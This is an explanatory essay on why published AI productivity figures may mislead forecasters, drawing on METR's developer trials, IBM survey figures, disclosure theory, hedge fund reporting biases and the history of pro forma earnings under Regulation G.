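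Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI.

The developers' estimate was therefore off by 39 percentage points, even after weeks of direct experience. With only 16 developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. But even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the developers' estimate was off by 22 points.

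The slowdown finding is out of date because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models from early 2025, and AI coding tools have improved greatly since then. The trial is still useful evidence of how well people judge their own speed, which has probably improved less.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the results don't rule out that AI had no effect on speed in either group.

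METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time needed for four of them but doesn't affect the other six. Using AI for all ten would save 20% of the total time. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, METR will measure no saving.

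The argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI helps with, and METR's first trial is a reason to be cautious about that assumption. However, developers could badly overestimate the average saving and still be right about which tasks benefit most. So METR's conclusion that the estimates are too low is plausible, but nobody knows how far too low they are.

It was also hard to tell how long tasks took, because some developers ran several AI agents at once (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) or worked on something else while an agent was busy. One developer completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. It is considering other study designs, including shorter trials with higher pay.

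Companies that want a control group will run into the same difficulty. They have to find employees who will work without AI, and the people who value AI most are the least likely to agree.

### IBM's 45%

IBM has presented investors with a figure for the perceived gain from its AI coding tool, Bob. In the press release for Bob's public launch in April 2026, IBM (2026) said that more than 80,000 of its employees were using the tool and that those surveyed had "self-reported an average productivity gain of 45%". IBM did not say in the release how many people it surveyed, how it chose them or what it asked.

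According to The Stack's *Big Blue says its sleeper AI tool 'Bob' boosted dev productivity 45%*, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told investors that adopting Bob internally had boosted developer productivity by 45%. IBM got that number by averaging users' opinions, but an investor who heard only Krishna's statement would have no reason to doubt that it was measured.

The figure also seems to have stayed the same as the number of users grew. Nicoud's *Meet Bob, a productivity tool that helps developers scale for enterprise*, an undated article on IBM's website, already gave 45% when Bob had about 10,000 users. One would expect the figure to change as the tool developed and spread from early volunteers to tens of thousands of other staff. IBM may have surveyed the larger group and got the same result, or it may have kept using the older one.

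IBM's release gives higher figures for particular teams. Developers on its Instana product reported that Bob cut the time they spent on selected tasks by 70%, which saved them an average of 10 hours a week. Those tasks must have taken about 14 hours a week before. In a 40-hour week, saving 10 hours frees 25% of a developer's time, which is still very large but much less than 70%.

A paper on an earlier IBM coding assistant, *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant*, is more informative about how such surveys work. Weisz, Kumar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 669 IBM employees who used the watsonx Code Assistant, one of the tools that Bob is replacing. On a scale from −3 to +3, where zero meant no effect, users rated its effect on the speed of their work at 0.57 on average and its effect on quality at 0.66. The researchers describe the improvement as small.

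They also report that 57.4% of users felt the assistant made them more effective and 42.6% felt it made them less effective. The second number is probably too high, because it includes people who scored exactly at the midpoint of the scale and may have felt no difference.

The respondents weren't a neutral sample either. IBM recruited 564 of the 669 through a training programme for the assistant, and completing the survey was part of the programme. Asked why they used the tool, 64% said they felt a responsibility to try new IBM products and 60% said their management had recommended it. Employees like these may praise the tool out of politeness, even in an anonymous survey.

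Weisz and colleagues report that, for privacy reasons, they had no access to usage records, so they couldn't compare people's answers with their actual use. They don't convert the ratings into a percentage productivity gain. Their results can't confirm or refute the 45% figure, because Bob is a newer and much more capable tool than the one they studied. Still, even inside IBM, a survey with a known method produced a far more modest result than the headline figure for Bob.

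### A field experiment that found real gains

Measured gains can be large too. Cui and colleagues ran randomised experiments with AI coding assistants at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a third large US company, and published the results in *Management Science*. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the experiments covered 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs and found an average productivity gain of 26%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, calls the study the largest peer-reviewed field experiment on the subject.

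This is much stronger evidence than a survey because the researchers compared developers' recorded work instead of asking them for estimates. Most of the gain came from junior developers, while senior developers who already knew their company's code showed little or no measurable improvement. That fits METR's first trial, in which all the developers were experts on their own projects. A company with many junior developers could gain a lot from a tool even if it does little for the most experienced staff.

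The 26% was also lower than the best-known earlier result. In a laboratory experiment by GitHub, which sells the Copilot coding assistant, 95 developers each wrote the same small piece of software, and those with Copilot finished 55% faster. *Vibe Coding* notes that this became the most repeated productivity figure in the research it reviews. GitHub measured the gain rather than relying on developers' perceptions, but only on a single two-hour task.

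A company also has to choose what to measure. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compares developers' opinions with logs of their activity. In the survey, 82.3% of respondents said AI tools had made them more productive. In the logs, the number of characters that AI users typed rose by an average of 587 a month, compared with 75 for developers who didn't use AI. Both the survey and the logs indicate that something changed, but characters typed, like the share of code written by AI, measure activity rather than productivity, so the logs can't show whether the developers were right.

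### How large the error is

Perceived gains are probably too high on average. METR (2026), in a report on a survey of technical workers, notes that surveys have tended to find larger gains than experiments. But most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, when the tools were much better, so some of the difference must come from progress in AI. The 19-point gap between IBM's 45% and the field experiment's 26%, for example, reflects different tools, developers and years as well as any exaggeration.

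METR knew of only one study, its own trial with 16 developers, that had compared perceived and measured gains for the same people on the same measure. The developers' 39-point error can't serve as a general correction. If IBM's 45% means that developers produce 45% more per hour, each task takes them 31% less time. Adding 39 points would turn that into an 8% slowdown, which is hard to believe of a 2026 coding tool. People who use AI every day may also have become better at judging what it does for them, or they may have forgotten how long the work used to take, and there is no good evidence either way.

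In METR's survey, the size of the reported gain from AI depended on the question. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. But when asked about the value of their work, the median respondent put it at 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI, depending on the wording. Speed can rise more than value because people start doing things that weren't worth the trouble before. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of their data in an hour instead of a week, but if they would never have spent a week on it, AI has not saved them a week of valuable work.

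Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group, although they may have overcorrected. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. The sample was also unrepresentative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more willing to take part.

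Almost all of this evidence comes from software development, where companies record much of what people do. Less is known about the accuracy of estimates by bank managers, salespeople or finance executives. A company could test this cheaply by giving a tool to a randomly chosen half of its teams and asking them to estimate their gain before showing them the measured result.

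## Which companies publish a figure, and which stay silent

A company can measure its AI savings with a perfect control group, and its figure can still mislead forecasters if companies with worse results kept theirs private. Selective disclosure means publishing a figure only when it is favourable or safe to publish. (Lawyers also use the phrase for giving some investors information before others.) Even if every published figure is correct, their average can be several times the average for all companies.

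Since around 1980, economists have studied when companies volunteer what they know. They began by showing that, under certain conditions, every company should publish its results, even if they are bad.

### Why investors' suspicion should force every company to publish

Suppose banks' gains from AI are spread evenly between 0% and 10%. Investors know this range, each bank knows its own gain, and a bank can stay silent but can't lie. If only banks with gains above 8% publish, the silent banks' gains run from 0% to 8%, so investors will value each silent bank as if it had gained the average, 4%. Any silent bank that gained more than 4% would then do better by publishing. Once those banks publish, the silent ones average 2%, so the banks between 2% and 4% publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every bank that gained anything has published.

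The same logic applies well beyond finance. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students who choose whether to reveal their grades. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves it for a salesman who knows more about a product than the buyer does, and who can withhold facts but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman's best strategy is to reveal everything that matters. Milgrom credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

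AI value figures don't meet these conditions well. Even a company that can't lie can choose its baseline and its realisation share, and those choices can make the result many times larger or smaller. Investors who know this have less reason to trust a published figure, and so less reason to punish a company for not publishing one.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports only the most favourable ones, and the buyer can't treat every omission as suspicious because the salesman didn't have time to mention everything. Similarly, a bank with 130 AI projects can describe three of them on an earnings call, and analysts won't be surprised that it picked good ones.

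### Two reasons why companies can stay silent

Publishing may be costly. The company may have to pay someone to produce and check the figure, or the figure may help its competitors. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that with such a cost, unravelling stops partway. Companies publish above some threshold and stay silent below it. Smith gives the condition for the threshold, which in words is:

Lowest gain worth publishing − cost of publishing = average gain of the silent companies

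In the bank example, suppose publishing reduces a bank's value by as much as one percentage point of gain adds. If a bank that gained 2% publishes, its value is the same as if it had gained 1% without publishing. If it stays silent, investors also value it as if it had gained 1%, the average for banks between 0% and 2%. The threshold is therefore 2%. With a reduction of three points, the threshold is 6%, and with five or more, no bank publishes.

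A company can also stay silent because investors don't know whether it has a figure. Milgrom had assumed that investors do know, and suggested relaxing that assumption. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move the share price but wouldn't affect future earnings. One answer, according to Smith, is that some managers have nothing to disclose and can't prove it. Investors therefore can't distinguish them from managers who are withholding bad news.

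If half the banks have never measured their AI gains, investors can't assume that a silent bank gained nothing, because it may be one of these banks, which gained 5% on average. Banks that have measured their gains would then publish only those above about 4.1%. Only 29% of all banks would publish, and they would report an average gain of 7.1%, compared with a true average of 5%.

Dye's explanation, that a silent company may have no figure to publish, probably fits AI better than Verrecchia's, that publishing is costly. Smith considers Dye's less suitable for earnings forecasts, since a company is bound to know something about its own earnings. But a company could easily not know what AI has saved it. Cost alone would reduce publication to one or two banks in a hundred in this example only if publishing cost a bank nearly five points, as much as the average bank gains from AI.

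### How far selection can raise the published average

Suppose the true gains of all companies follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 3%. Only companies with gains above 4% publish. That threshold is one standard deviation above the mean, and 16% of companies exceed it. Their average gain is:

Published average = mean + standard deviation × (height of the bell curve at the threshold ÷ share that publishes)

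= 1% + 3% × (0.242 ÷ 0.159) = 5.6%

The height is that of a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A forecaster who took the published average as typical would overstate the gain more than fivefold. The 84% of companies that published no figure gained about 0.1% on average.

The calculation assumes that companies know their true gains. If they measure them with error, companies that overestimate are also more likely to publish. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 3% too, and companies publish when their measured gain exceeds 4%. Then 24% publish, and they report an average gain of 6.5% when their true average is 3.7%, even though all of them report honestly.

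The bias grows as fewer companies publish figures, and very few seem to publish them for AI. Maricic's team searched 919 earnings calls, held by 60 major US-listed financial firms since January 2023, for a specific dollar amount that AI had saved or earned. Only S&P Global had given one. Analysts had asked for such a figure 29 times and never got it. Among 100 major US companies outside technology, communications and finance, only FedEx had given one on a call, which brings the total to two companies out of 160.

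If all 160 companies knew their gains, and only the size of the gain decided who published, the two that published would be the top 1.25% by gain. Their expected average gain would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true mean. With a true mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 3%, that would be 8.8%.

Maricic's narrow count excludes the sums that Bank of America and JPMorgan gave at investor conferences, as well as percentages, hours saved and figures in annual reports. It also leaves out technology companies, which may well talk about AI gains the most. So more than two in 160 large companies have published some kind of AI value figure. Maricic sells advice on AI costs, which gives him a reason to portray companies as unsure of their returns, but others can check his count because transcripts of these calls are public. Goldman Sachs's counts are similar. In each of the last three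 quarters it reported on, 1% or 2% of S&P 500 companies quantified AI's effect on their earnings.

### Why size alone rarely decides

S&P Global's gain of $9 million a year was less than 0.1% of its 2022 revenue of about $11 billion. FedEx's surcharge benefit of more than $180 million was about 0.2% of its annual revenue of roughly $88 billion. The two companies probably published these gains because they were easy to count. FedEx bills the surcharge to its customers, and transcription has a market price, so S&P Global could compare its own tool with what it would otherwise have paid. A less likely explanation is that these are the two largest gains among 160 companies, which would mean AI has done very little for any of them.

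The bias in published figures depends heavily on why other companies stay silent. The table shows the average gain we would expect two publishing companies out of 160 to report under different assumptions about that silence, if the true mean gain is 1% and the standard deviation is 3%.

| How companies decide | Expected published average |
|---|---|
| All know their gain, and only the two largest publish | 8.8% |
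| Only about four know their gain, and those above average publish | 3.4% |
| Size matters a little (a correlation of 0.3 between gain and tendency to publish) | 3.3% |
| Size doesn't matter | 1.0% |

The second row uses Dye's model, in which any company that knows its gain is above average publishes it. If only two companies publish, very few can have known their gains. The third row multiplies the full bias of 2.6 standard deviations by the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things move together. With only two companies, chance could also shift the average a lot in any row.

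The published average could even be too low if the companies with the largest gains are the most secretive. Smith distinguishes good news that discourages competitors from good news that attracts them. A bank that reveals how much a fraud-detection model saves shows other banks that the model is worth copying. In one theoretical study Smith describes, companies disclose only moderate results because disclosing the best ones would provoke a response that harms the company. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it withheld evidence of fast progress in its own AI research.

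Many companies also have no figure they trust. Goldman Sachs's chief executive, David Solomon, told an analyst in January 2026, "We don't have the full confidence to put information out publicly." His bank apparently has some information but doubts it, which is reasonable because a baseline is hard to choose. Maricic thinks this is normal for a new technology, because companies have to invest in new processes and skills before they see the benefits.

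US securities law gives companies another reason to be cautious about reporting past savings. Since 1995, it has protected them from many investor lawsuits over forecasts, if they label the forecasts as such and warn what could go wrong. It doesn't protect statements about what has already happened in the same way. A finance chief who forecasts that AI will save $500 million therefore takes less legal risk than one who announces that it has already saved that much and can't document it.

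Research on earnings calls supports both the suspicious and the innocent readings of silence. In *Non‐Answers During Conference Calls*, Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021) used a language-analysis program and found that managers explicitly didn't answer about 11% of analysts' questions. According to Stanford GSB's *What Executives Are Really Saying When They Dodge Questions*, the managers refused to answer, said they didn't have the information, or offered to discuss it after the call. All 29 requests in Maricic's count went unmet, but his standard was stricter, since a long reply without a number would count as an answer for Gow and colleagues but not for him.

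Gow and colleagues also found that managers tended not to answer questions about performance, but less so when performance was good, as one would expect if managers hide bad news. But managers also tended not to answer questions about commercially sensitive information, especially where competition was intense. In an earlier version of the study, Gow and colleagues reported that companies were more willing to disclose before they raised capital. The timing of a company's first AI figure may therefore depend more on when it needs investors than on when its AI began to produce returns.

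Investors seem to punish evasion in general. In *Analysis of earnings calls*, Wöbbeking reports from a study of 1.2 million answers that a company's share price falls shortly after its managers dodge questions. Such suspicion should push companies to disclose their figures one after another. But hardly any bank gives an AI figure, so investors learn little from one bank's silence, and no bank has much to fear from staying silent.

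### What companies talk about instead

Companies that don't give a figure still talk a lot about AI. St. Louis Fed economists analysed 490,000 earnings calls from 5,198 US public companies between 2000 and 2025. They extracted each sentence containing a word such as "productive" or "efficiency", along with the neighbouring sentences. They then used a small language model to classify whether each passage was really about the firm's productivity, whether it involved AI, whether productivity was rising or falling, and whether the speaker meant the past, present or future. This left about 911,000 sentences.

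Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, almost none of the executives' sentences about productivity mentioned AI. By the end of 2025, about 15% did. Executives usually talk about future productivity gains, but they do so more often when they mention AI, in 95% of sentences compared with roughly three-quarters of the others. They also describe productivity as increasing in 95% of the AI sentences, compared with 75% of the others.

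The lack of bad news is only weak evidence of selective disclosure, because most of these sentences are about plans, and companies don't plan to become less productive. Executives almost never mention a reduction in productivity, though AI would have caused one at 37% of companies if gains had a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 3%. The tone of the few sentences about gains already made would be a better test, but the St. Louis Fed's summary doesn't break it down.

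The economists don't give an error rate for the language model. If it mislabelled just 3% of the sentences about the future, those errors would make up more than half of the 5% labelled as about the past or present. The study also counts sentences rather than companies, so one talkative chief executive can outweigh several quiet ones. It is good evidence that executives mostly discuss expectations, but it can't show how many companies have realised a gain.

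Companies are more guarded in their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) examined about 33,000 annual, quarterly and current reports from companies that had belonged to the S&P 500 at some point between 2017 and 2025. A keyword search found 26,279 passages about AI. Karasan counted a passage as describing actual use only if it named the company or one of its units, the technology and the application, and stated that the technology was in use. A passage saying that the company uses machine learning to route customer requests would qualify, but one saying that it plans to do so would not.

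A language model classified every passage three times, and a passage counted as describing actual use if at least two of the runs classified it that way. The model still missed more than two-fifths of the real reports of use, so Karasan corrected the totals using a human review of 1,000 passages. He compared the person's answer with the model's for each one, and gave the difference more weight if the passage represented many unreviewed ones. The correction raised the share of passages describing actual use across all years from 11.6% to 16.5%.

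| | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI passages per 100 filings | 29.3 | 185.4 |
| Passages describing actual use per 100 filings | 7.6 | 24.9 |
| Share describing actual use | 25.76% | 13.45% |

The number of AI passages grew more than sixfold, while reports of actual use grew a little over threefold, so counting passages would overstate the growth in AI use. The share of passages reporting actual use fell, which could be mistaken for a decline in use. That share also fell by about 13 percentage points when Karasan held the mix of industries and filing types constant, so a change in that mix doesn't explain the fall. He didn't follow the same companies over time, so a change in which companies within an industry write about AI could still explain part of it.

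In 2023, AI passages rose from 44 to 71 per 100 filings, while reports of use stayed at about nine. Reports of use then rose to 25 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. Companies may have started discussing AI because investors expected it, and started using it more widely a year later, although Karasan didn't test this.

Plans account for very little of the growth in AI passages in the filings. Their share fell from about 7% in the earlier period to 6% in the later one, while the share of general or uncertain passages rose from 66% to 81%. These results are compatible with the St. Louis Fed's 95% because its economists looked only at sentences about productivity, while Karasan included everything companies write about AI, such as warnings about legal and security risks.

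Several passages can describe the same application, so the tripling doesn't mean that three times as many companies use AI. The keyword search also misses AI that companies describe in other words or don't mention. More importantly for a forecaster, a passage can count as actual use without any evidence that the system saves money. The filings roughly show how much companies say they use AI, but not what they gain from it.

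### Goldman Sachs's 30%

Goldman Sachs's median gain of around 30% is probably the best-known summary of what companies report. *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the counts behind it, from calls about the fourth quarter of 2025. A record 70% of S&P 500 management teams discussed AI, and 54% discussed it in connection with productivity and efficiency. But only 10% quantified its effect on a specific use, so the median describes about 50 companies at most.

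Suppose those companies' average gain was also 30%. The average for the S&P 500 would be 3% if the other 90% gained nothing on the same tasks, and 30% if they gained just as much but didn't publish it. Goldman's count is compatible with both averages, and with one below 3% if AI made some of the silent companies slower.

Other evidence can narrow the range for some tasks. In software development, randomised experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company found an average gain of 26%, close to Goldman's median. The developers used older tools, and companies that agree to an experiment may not be typical either. Still, the result suggests that a 30% gain in coding is believable at a large company. Customer support, the other main source of Goldman's figures, would need its own experiments.

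Companies also choose which of their tasks to report, and this can inflate the figures even if every company publishes. Suppose each company measures AI on ten tasks, and the true gains have a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If each reports only its best task, the average reported gain will be about 25%. Milgrom's salesman would likewise choose the most favorable fact if his buyer could take in only one. Every company in this example publishes a figure, so accounting for silent companies wouldn't correct the error.

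By the second quarter of 2026, the share of companies that quantified a specific use had risen only to 11%, and 2% quantified an effect on earnings, according to *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?* (2026). Goldman's strategists also found that median earnings grew by 17% at companies that gave productivity figures and by 14% at the rest, as reported in PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Spending Not Boosting Corporate Earnings*. They called the difference small and statistically insignificant, meaning it could easily be due to chance.

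That result means that, so far, a company's willingness to give an AI figure is a poor guide to how well the company is doing. The published gains could still be real, because a 30% gain on a few tasks can be too small across the whole company to show up in one quarter's earnings.

### How researchers measured the same bias in hedge funds

Measuring the selection bias in AI value figures directly would require the figures that companies kept private. Researchers have come close to such a measurement for hedge funds, which are private investment funds for institutions and wealthy individuals. Hedge funds don't have to publish their returns, but many report them to commercial databases because investors use these to look for funds.

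A manager can start a fund quietly and begin reporting to the database only after a good year. The database then typically adds the earlier returns as well, a practice known as backfilling. Funds that start badly may never report, so the early returns in the database come mostly from funds that did well. This raises the average, an error called backfill bias. Funds that perform badly also tend to stop reporting. If the database deletes their records, only the more successful funds remain, which causes survivorship bias.

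*Performance Characteristics of Hedge Funds and Commodity Funds* (2000), by William Fung and David Hsieh, used a database that had kept the records of defunct funds since 1994. It found that survivorship bias raised average hedge fund returns by about 3 percentage points a year and backfill bias by about 1.4. If a database with both biases showed an average return of 12%, the true figure would be less than 8%.

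In *Hedge Funds: Risk and Return* (2005), Burton Malkiel and Atanu Saha reported larger errors. They put survivorship bias at about 4.4 points a year and found that backfilled returns were more than 5 points higher than returns reported at the time. The 5-point figure isn't directly comparable with Fung and Hsieh's 1.4 points, because it is the gap between backfilled and other returns rather than the effect on the overall average. If a quarter of a database's returns were backfilled, a 5-point gap would raise the average by 1.25 points.

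The basic correction for survivorship bias is to keep the returns of funds that have stopped reporting. Fung and Hsieh dropped each fund's first 12 months of returns to correct for backfill bias. This is crude, since some funds backfill several years and others none. When a database records the date each fund joined, researchers can do better by dropping every return from before that date.

Neither correction deals with funds that never report. Vikas Agarwal, Vyacheslav Fos and Wei Jiang studied these funds in *Inferring Reporting-Related Biases in Hedge Fund Databases from Hedge Fund Equity Holdings* (2013). Large investment managers in the US must tell the SEC every quarter which US shares they hold, whether or not they report to a database, so the researchers used these holdings to compare the performance of funds that report and funds that don't.

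One study found that funds began reporting after unusually good returns that didn't last, and that returns got worse after funds stopped reporting. Funds that reported did significantly better than funds that didn't by one measure of performance, but not by others. Some funds presumably stayed silent because they were failing, and others because they had enough investors already or wanted to protect their strategies. So success strongly affected when a fund started to report, but was a much weaker guide to whether it reported at all.

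AI value figures probably have a similar timing problem. A company is more likely to publish its first figure after a good year, so its later figures are better evidence than the first. DBS, for example, would have found it awkward to stop publishing figures after a bad year once it had publicly set its S$1 billion target. Bank of America, Société Générale and Commerzbank have now built AI savings into their plans, and PYMNTS points out that this gives investors a number to hold them to. Their results will be more useful if they keep reporting them even when they miss the plan. Forecasters should also keep a record of figures that companies later stop publishing, as researchers do with defunct funds.

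AI has no equivalent of the mandatory SEC holdings reports. The closest substitute is a confidential survey, in which researchers approach companies instead of waiting for them to publish. Executives can decline, but those who answer have little reason to hide a disappointing result. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity. Companies that see no effect rarely appear in a list of published AI gains.

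## Company-defined earnings and the rule that required reconciliation

A company that publishes an AI value figure has to define it itself, because no accounting standard does. Companies have long had the same freedom with profit. Pro forma, or non-GAAP, earnings are profit recalculated by the company's own rules, usually by leaving out some expenses. (GAAP, or generally accepted accounting principles, is the US accounting standard.) They are the best-measured case of companies defining their own measures, because each company must also publish its official profit and researchers can check later whether the excluded expenses recurred.

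### AT&T's fourth quarter of 2001

AT&T lost 39 cents a share under GAAP in the last quarter of 2001, but the headline of its press release announced earnings of 5 cents a share. *The Predictive Value of Expenses Excluded from Pro Forma Earnings* (Doyle, Lundholm and Soliman, 2003) shows how AT&T got from one number to the other.

| Line | Cents per share |
|---|---|
| GAAP result | −39 |
| Add back special items | +18 |
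| Operating result | −21 |
| Add back other exclusions | +26 |
| Pro forma earnings | +5 |

Special items are expenses that a company presents as unusual or unlikely to recur. AT&T's were mainly severance pay from a restructuring. The other exclusions included losses on selling businesses, reductions in the recorded value of assets, AT&T's share of losses at companies it partly owned, and a large amount it described only as "other". Without these exclusions, AT&T would have reported a loss of 21 cents a share.

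AT&T beat analysts' forecast of 4 cents by a penny after excluding 44 cents of expenses. The analysts must have excluded similar expenses too, or they would have forecast a loss. A brief description of the exclusions first appeared on page 5 of the press release, and a GAAP income statement on page 17.

Many other companies did the same. The Wall Street Journal found that 300 companies in the S&P 500 left some expenses out of their earnings in the second quarter of 2001. It also found that these exclusions accounted for 60% of pro forma earnings. The SEC's chief accountant had already nicknamed the measure "earnings before the bad stuff".

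### Whether the excluded expenses came back

Companies usually defend excluding an expense by saying it is a one-off or doesn't involve cash. If that is true, an expense excluded this quarter should not help investors predict the company's cash in later years.

Doyle and colleagues tested this on 143,462 quarterly results from 1988 to 1999. They compared each result with the company's operating cash flow (the cash its ordinary business brings in) over the next three years. They held constant the company's sales growth and the gap between its current profit and cash flow.

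| One dollar this quarter of | Operating cash over the next three years |
|---|---|
| Pro forma earnings | $7.90 more |
| All excluded expenses | $3.33 less |
| Special items alone | No significant difference |
| Other exclusions alone | $6.42 less |

The last two rows come from a second calculation, in which a dollar of pro forma earnings predicted $8.18 more cash. A dollar of other exclusions predicted a decrease almost four-fifths as large. Special items turned out much as companies said they would. The expenses that kept recurring were in the vaguer category of other exclusions, which made up 26 of AT&T's 44 cents.

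Later researchers have criticised the use of cash flow for this test. A company that records severance pay in December and pays it in March will have less cash in March, even if it never lays anyone off again. But severance is a special item, and special items showed no such effect. Doyle and colleagues also got similar results when they predicted later GAAP earnings instead of cash.

The researchers took the companies' own earnings figures from I/B/E/S, a database of analysts' forecasts and company results, rather than from press releases. The database figures may differ from what a company announced, but in a check of 50 press releases, 48 prominently featured the same number.

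Companies that report a net benefit from AI face a similar choice about which costs to leave out. A company might exclude staff training or data preparation as a one-off startup cost, but training is a recurring cost if the company replaces its AI tools every year and retrains its staff each time.

### Why later share prices show that investors were misled

Pro forma earnings would have done investors little harm if investors had understood what these figures left out. Companies also published their GAAP results, so investors could calculate the total exclusions by subtraction. If they had drawn the right conclusions, share prices would have adjusted within days, and the exclusions would not have predicted how the shares performed afterwards.

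Share prices adjusted a little at first. In the three days around an announcement, companies with larger exclusions had lower returns than others with similar results. But their shares kept doing worse for up to three years, presumably as investors discovered that the excluded expenses were recurring.

To measure the size of the mistake, Doyle and colleagues sorted companies that had exclusions into ten groups each month by their level of other exclusions. They calculated the return from buying shares in the lowest group and selling short the highest. (A short seller sells borrowed shares and profits if the price falls.) This portfolio earned an average of 29.9% over three years and made money in 10 of the 11 years in which the researchers started it.

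More than half of that return came from companies in the lowest tenth, which had left out gains and so reported pro forma earnings below their GAAP earnings. Their shares beat the market by 17.3% over three years, while shares of companies in the highest tenth trailed it by 12.6%. Investors apparently relied too much on the pro forma figures of both groups.

The researchers built 999 random portfolios of companies with similar size and valuation, and none did as well over three years. This is evidence against the explanation that the portfolio earned more because it held riskier shares, which tend to have higher returns. The timing is a more serious weakness, because the portfolio had earned only 5.0% after two years and most of the return came in the third. A calculation that controlled for more company characteristics showed a more even return of 8.3% after one year, 14.9% after two and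 31.2% after three. So the evidence that investors made a mistake is good, but the 29.9% depends heavily on the holding period.

The study also can't show what managers intended. A manager who sincerely believes that this year's restructuring is the last can still mislead investors.

### The case for company-defined earnings

Suppose a company earns $100 million from its ordinary business and loses $60 million when a warehouse burns down. Its GAAP profit before tax is $40 million, but a measure that leaves out the fire gives $100 million, which is a better starting point for an investor forecasting next year's profit.

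Evidence from many companies supports this, though the advantage can be small. Kolev, Marquardt and McVay (2008), in *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting*, report that non-GAAP earnings had a correlation of 0.78 with the next year's operating income, compared with 0.75 for GAAP earnings. Several earlier studies also found that share prices react more strongly to non-GAAP earnings than to GAAP earnings. That is weaker evidence, because prices would react the same way if investors were being misled.

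Doyle and colleagues object to ignoring the exclusions, but their results support part of the defence of pro forma earnings. A dollar of pro forma earnings raised predicted cash by more than a dollar of exclusions lowered it, so an investor learns more from seeing the two amounts separately than from the GAAP total that combines them.

The newest evidence also suggests that non-GAAP earnings are more useful than the early critics feared. In *A Decade Later*, Ashby, Christensen and colleagues (2026) studied results up to 2023 and measured persistence, which is how strongly an amount this quarter predicts the company's later operating performance. In the most recent decade, non-GAAP earnings were 4.4 to 9.4 times as persistent as the items companies excluded from them.

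But the exclusions have also got worse. They are more than twice as persistent as in 2003 to 2012, and managers now leave recurring items out of 88.6% of their non-GAAP figures. The largest exclusions used to include irregular costs such as legal settlements, and now include regular ones such as paying employees in shares. In a hand-checked sample, more than a third of recent results had an exclusion too unusual to fit any common category. Ashby and colleagues conclude that investors should keep using the measures but give more weight to what companies leave out.

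AI value figures don't yet have the same defence, because nobody seems to have tested whether a company's published AI savings predict its later profit. The closest evidence is a Goldman Sachs comparison that found no significant difference in earnings growth between companies that gave productivity figures and companies that didn't.

### What Regulation G required

The SEC warned companies about pro forma earnings in December 2001. A month later it brought a case against Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts, whose pro forma earnings left out special losses but kept special gains. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after several large accounting scandals, Congress told the SEC to regulate such measures. The resulting rule, Regulation G, took effect on 28 March 2003.

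Under Regulation G, a company that publishes a non-GAAP financial measure must also give the most directly comparable GAAP figure and a reconciliation, usually a table showing the amount of each adjustment between the two. The rule leaves companies a lot of freedom over which expenses to exclude. AT&T could still have announced earnings of 5 cents a share, but it would also have had to show the 39-cent loss and the 44 cents of exclusions.

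A company with an operating loss could still report a gain on a measure of its own, as Groupon, which sells discount vouchers, did in 2011. In its June filing to sell shares to the public, it reported an operating loss of $420 million for 2010 and a gain of $61 million in "adjusted consolidated segment operating income". To get from the loss to the gain, it added back $242 million of online marketing, $203 million of acquisition-related costs and $36 million of pay in shares.

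Groupon argued that the marketing was an investment in winning subscribers and that it would cut this spending once it had grown. But its growth depended on the marketing, and a company that must keep advertising to find customers can't treat the cost as a one-off. Because Groupon had published a reconciliation, anyone could subtract the marketing cost and see that the $61 million gain became a $181 million loss. Many commentators made similar calculations, the SEC's staff objected, and Groupon dropped the measure from its filing that August.

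### What changed after the SEC stepped in

Kolev and colleagues compared 104,954 quarterly results from before and after the SEC's intervention. They measured how much a dollar of exclusions reduced a company's operating income over the next four quarters. An expense that recurred in full every quarter would reduce it by $4, and a one-off would not reduce it at all. A dollar of exclusions predicted 55 cents of later expenses before the intervention and 24 cents afterwards.

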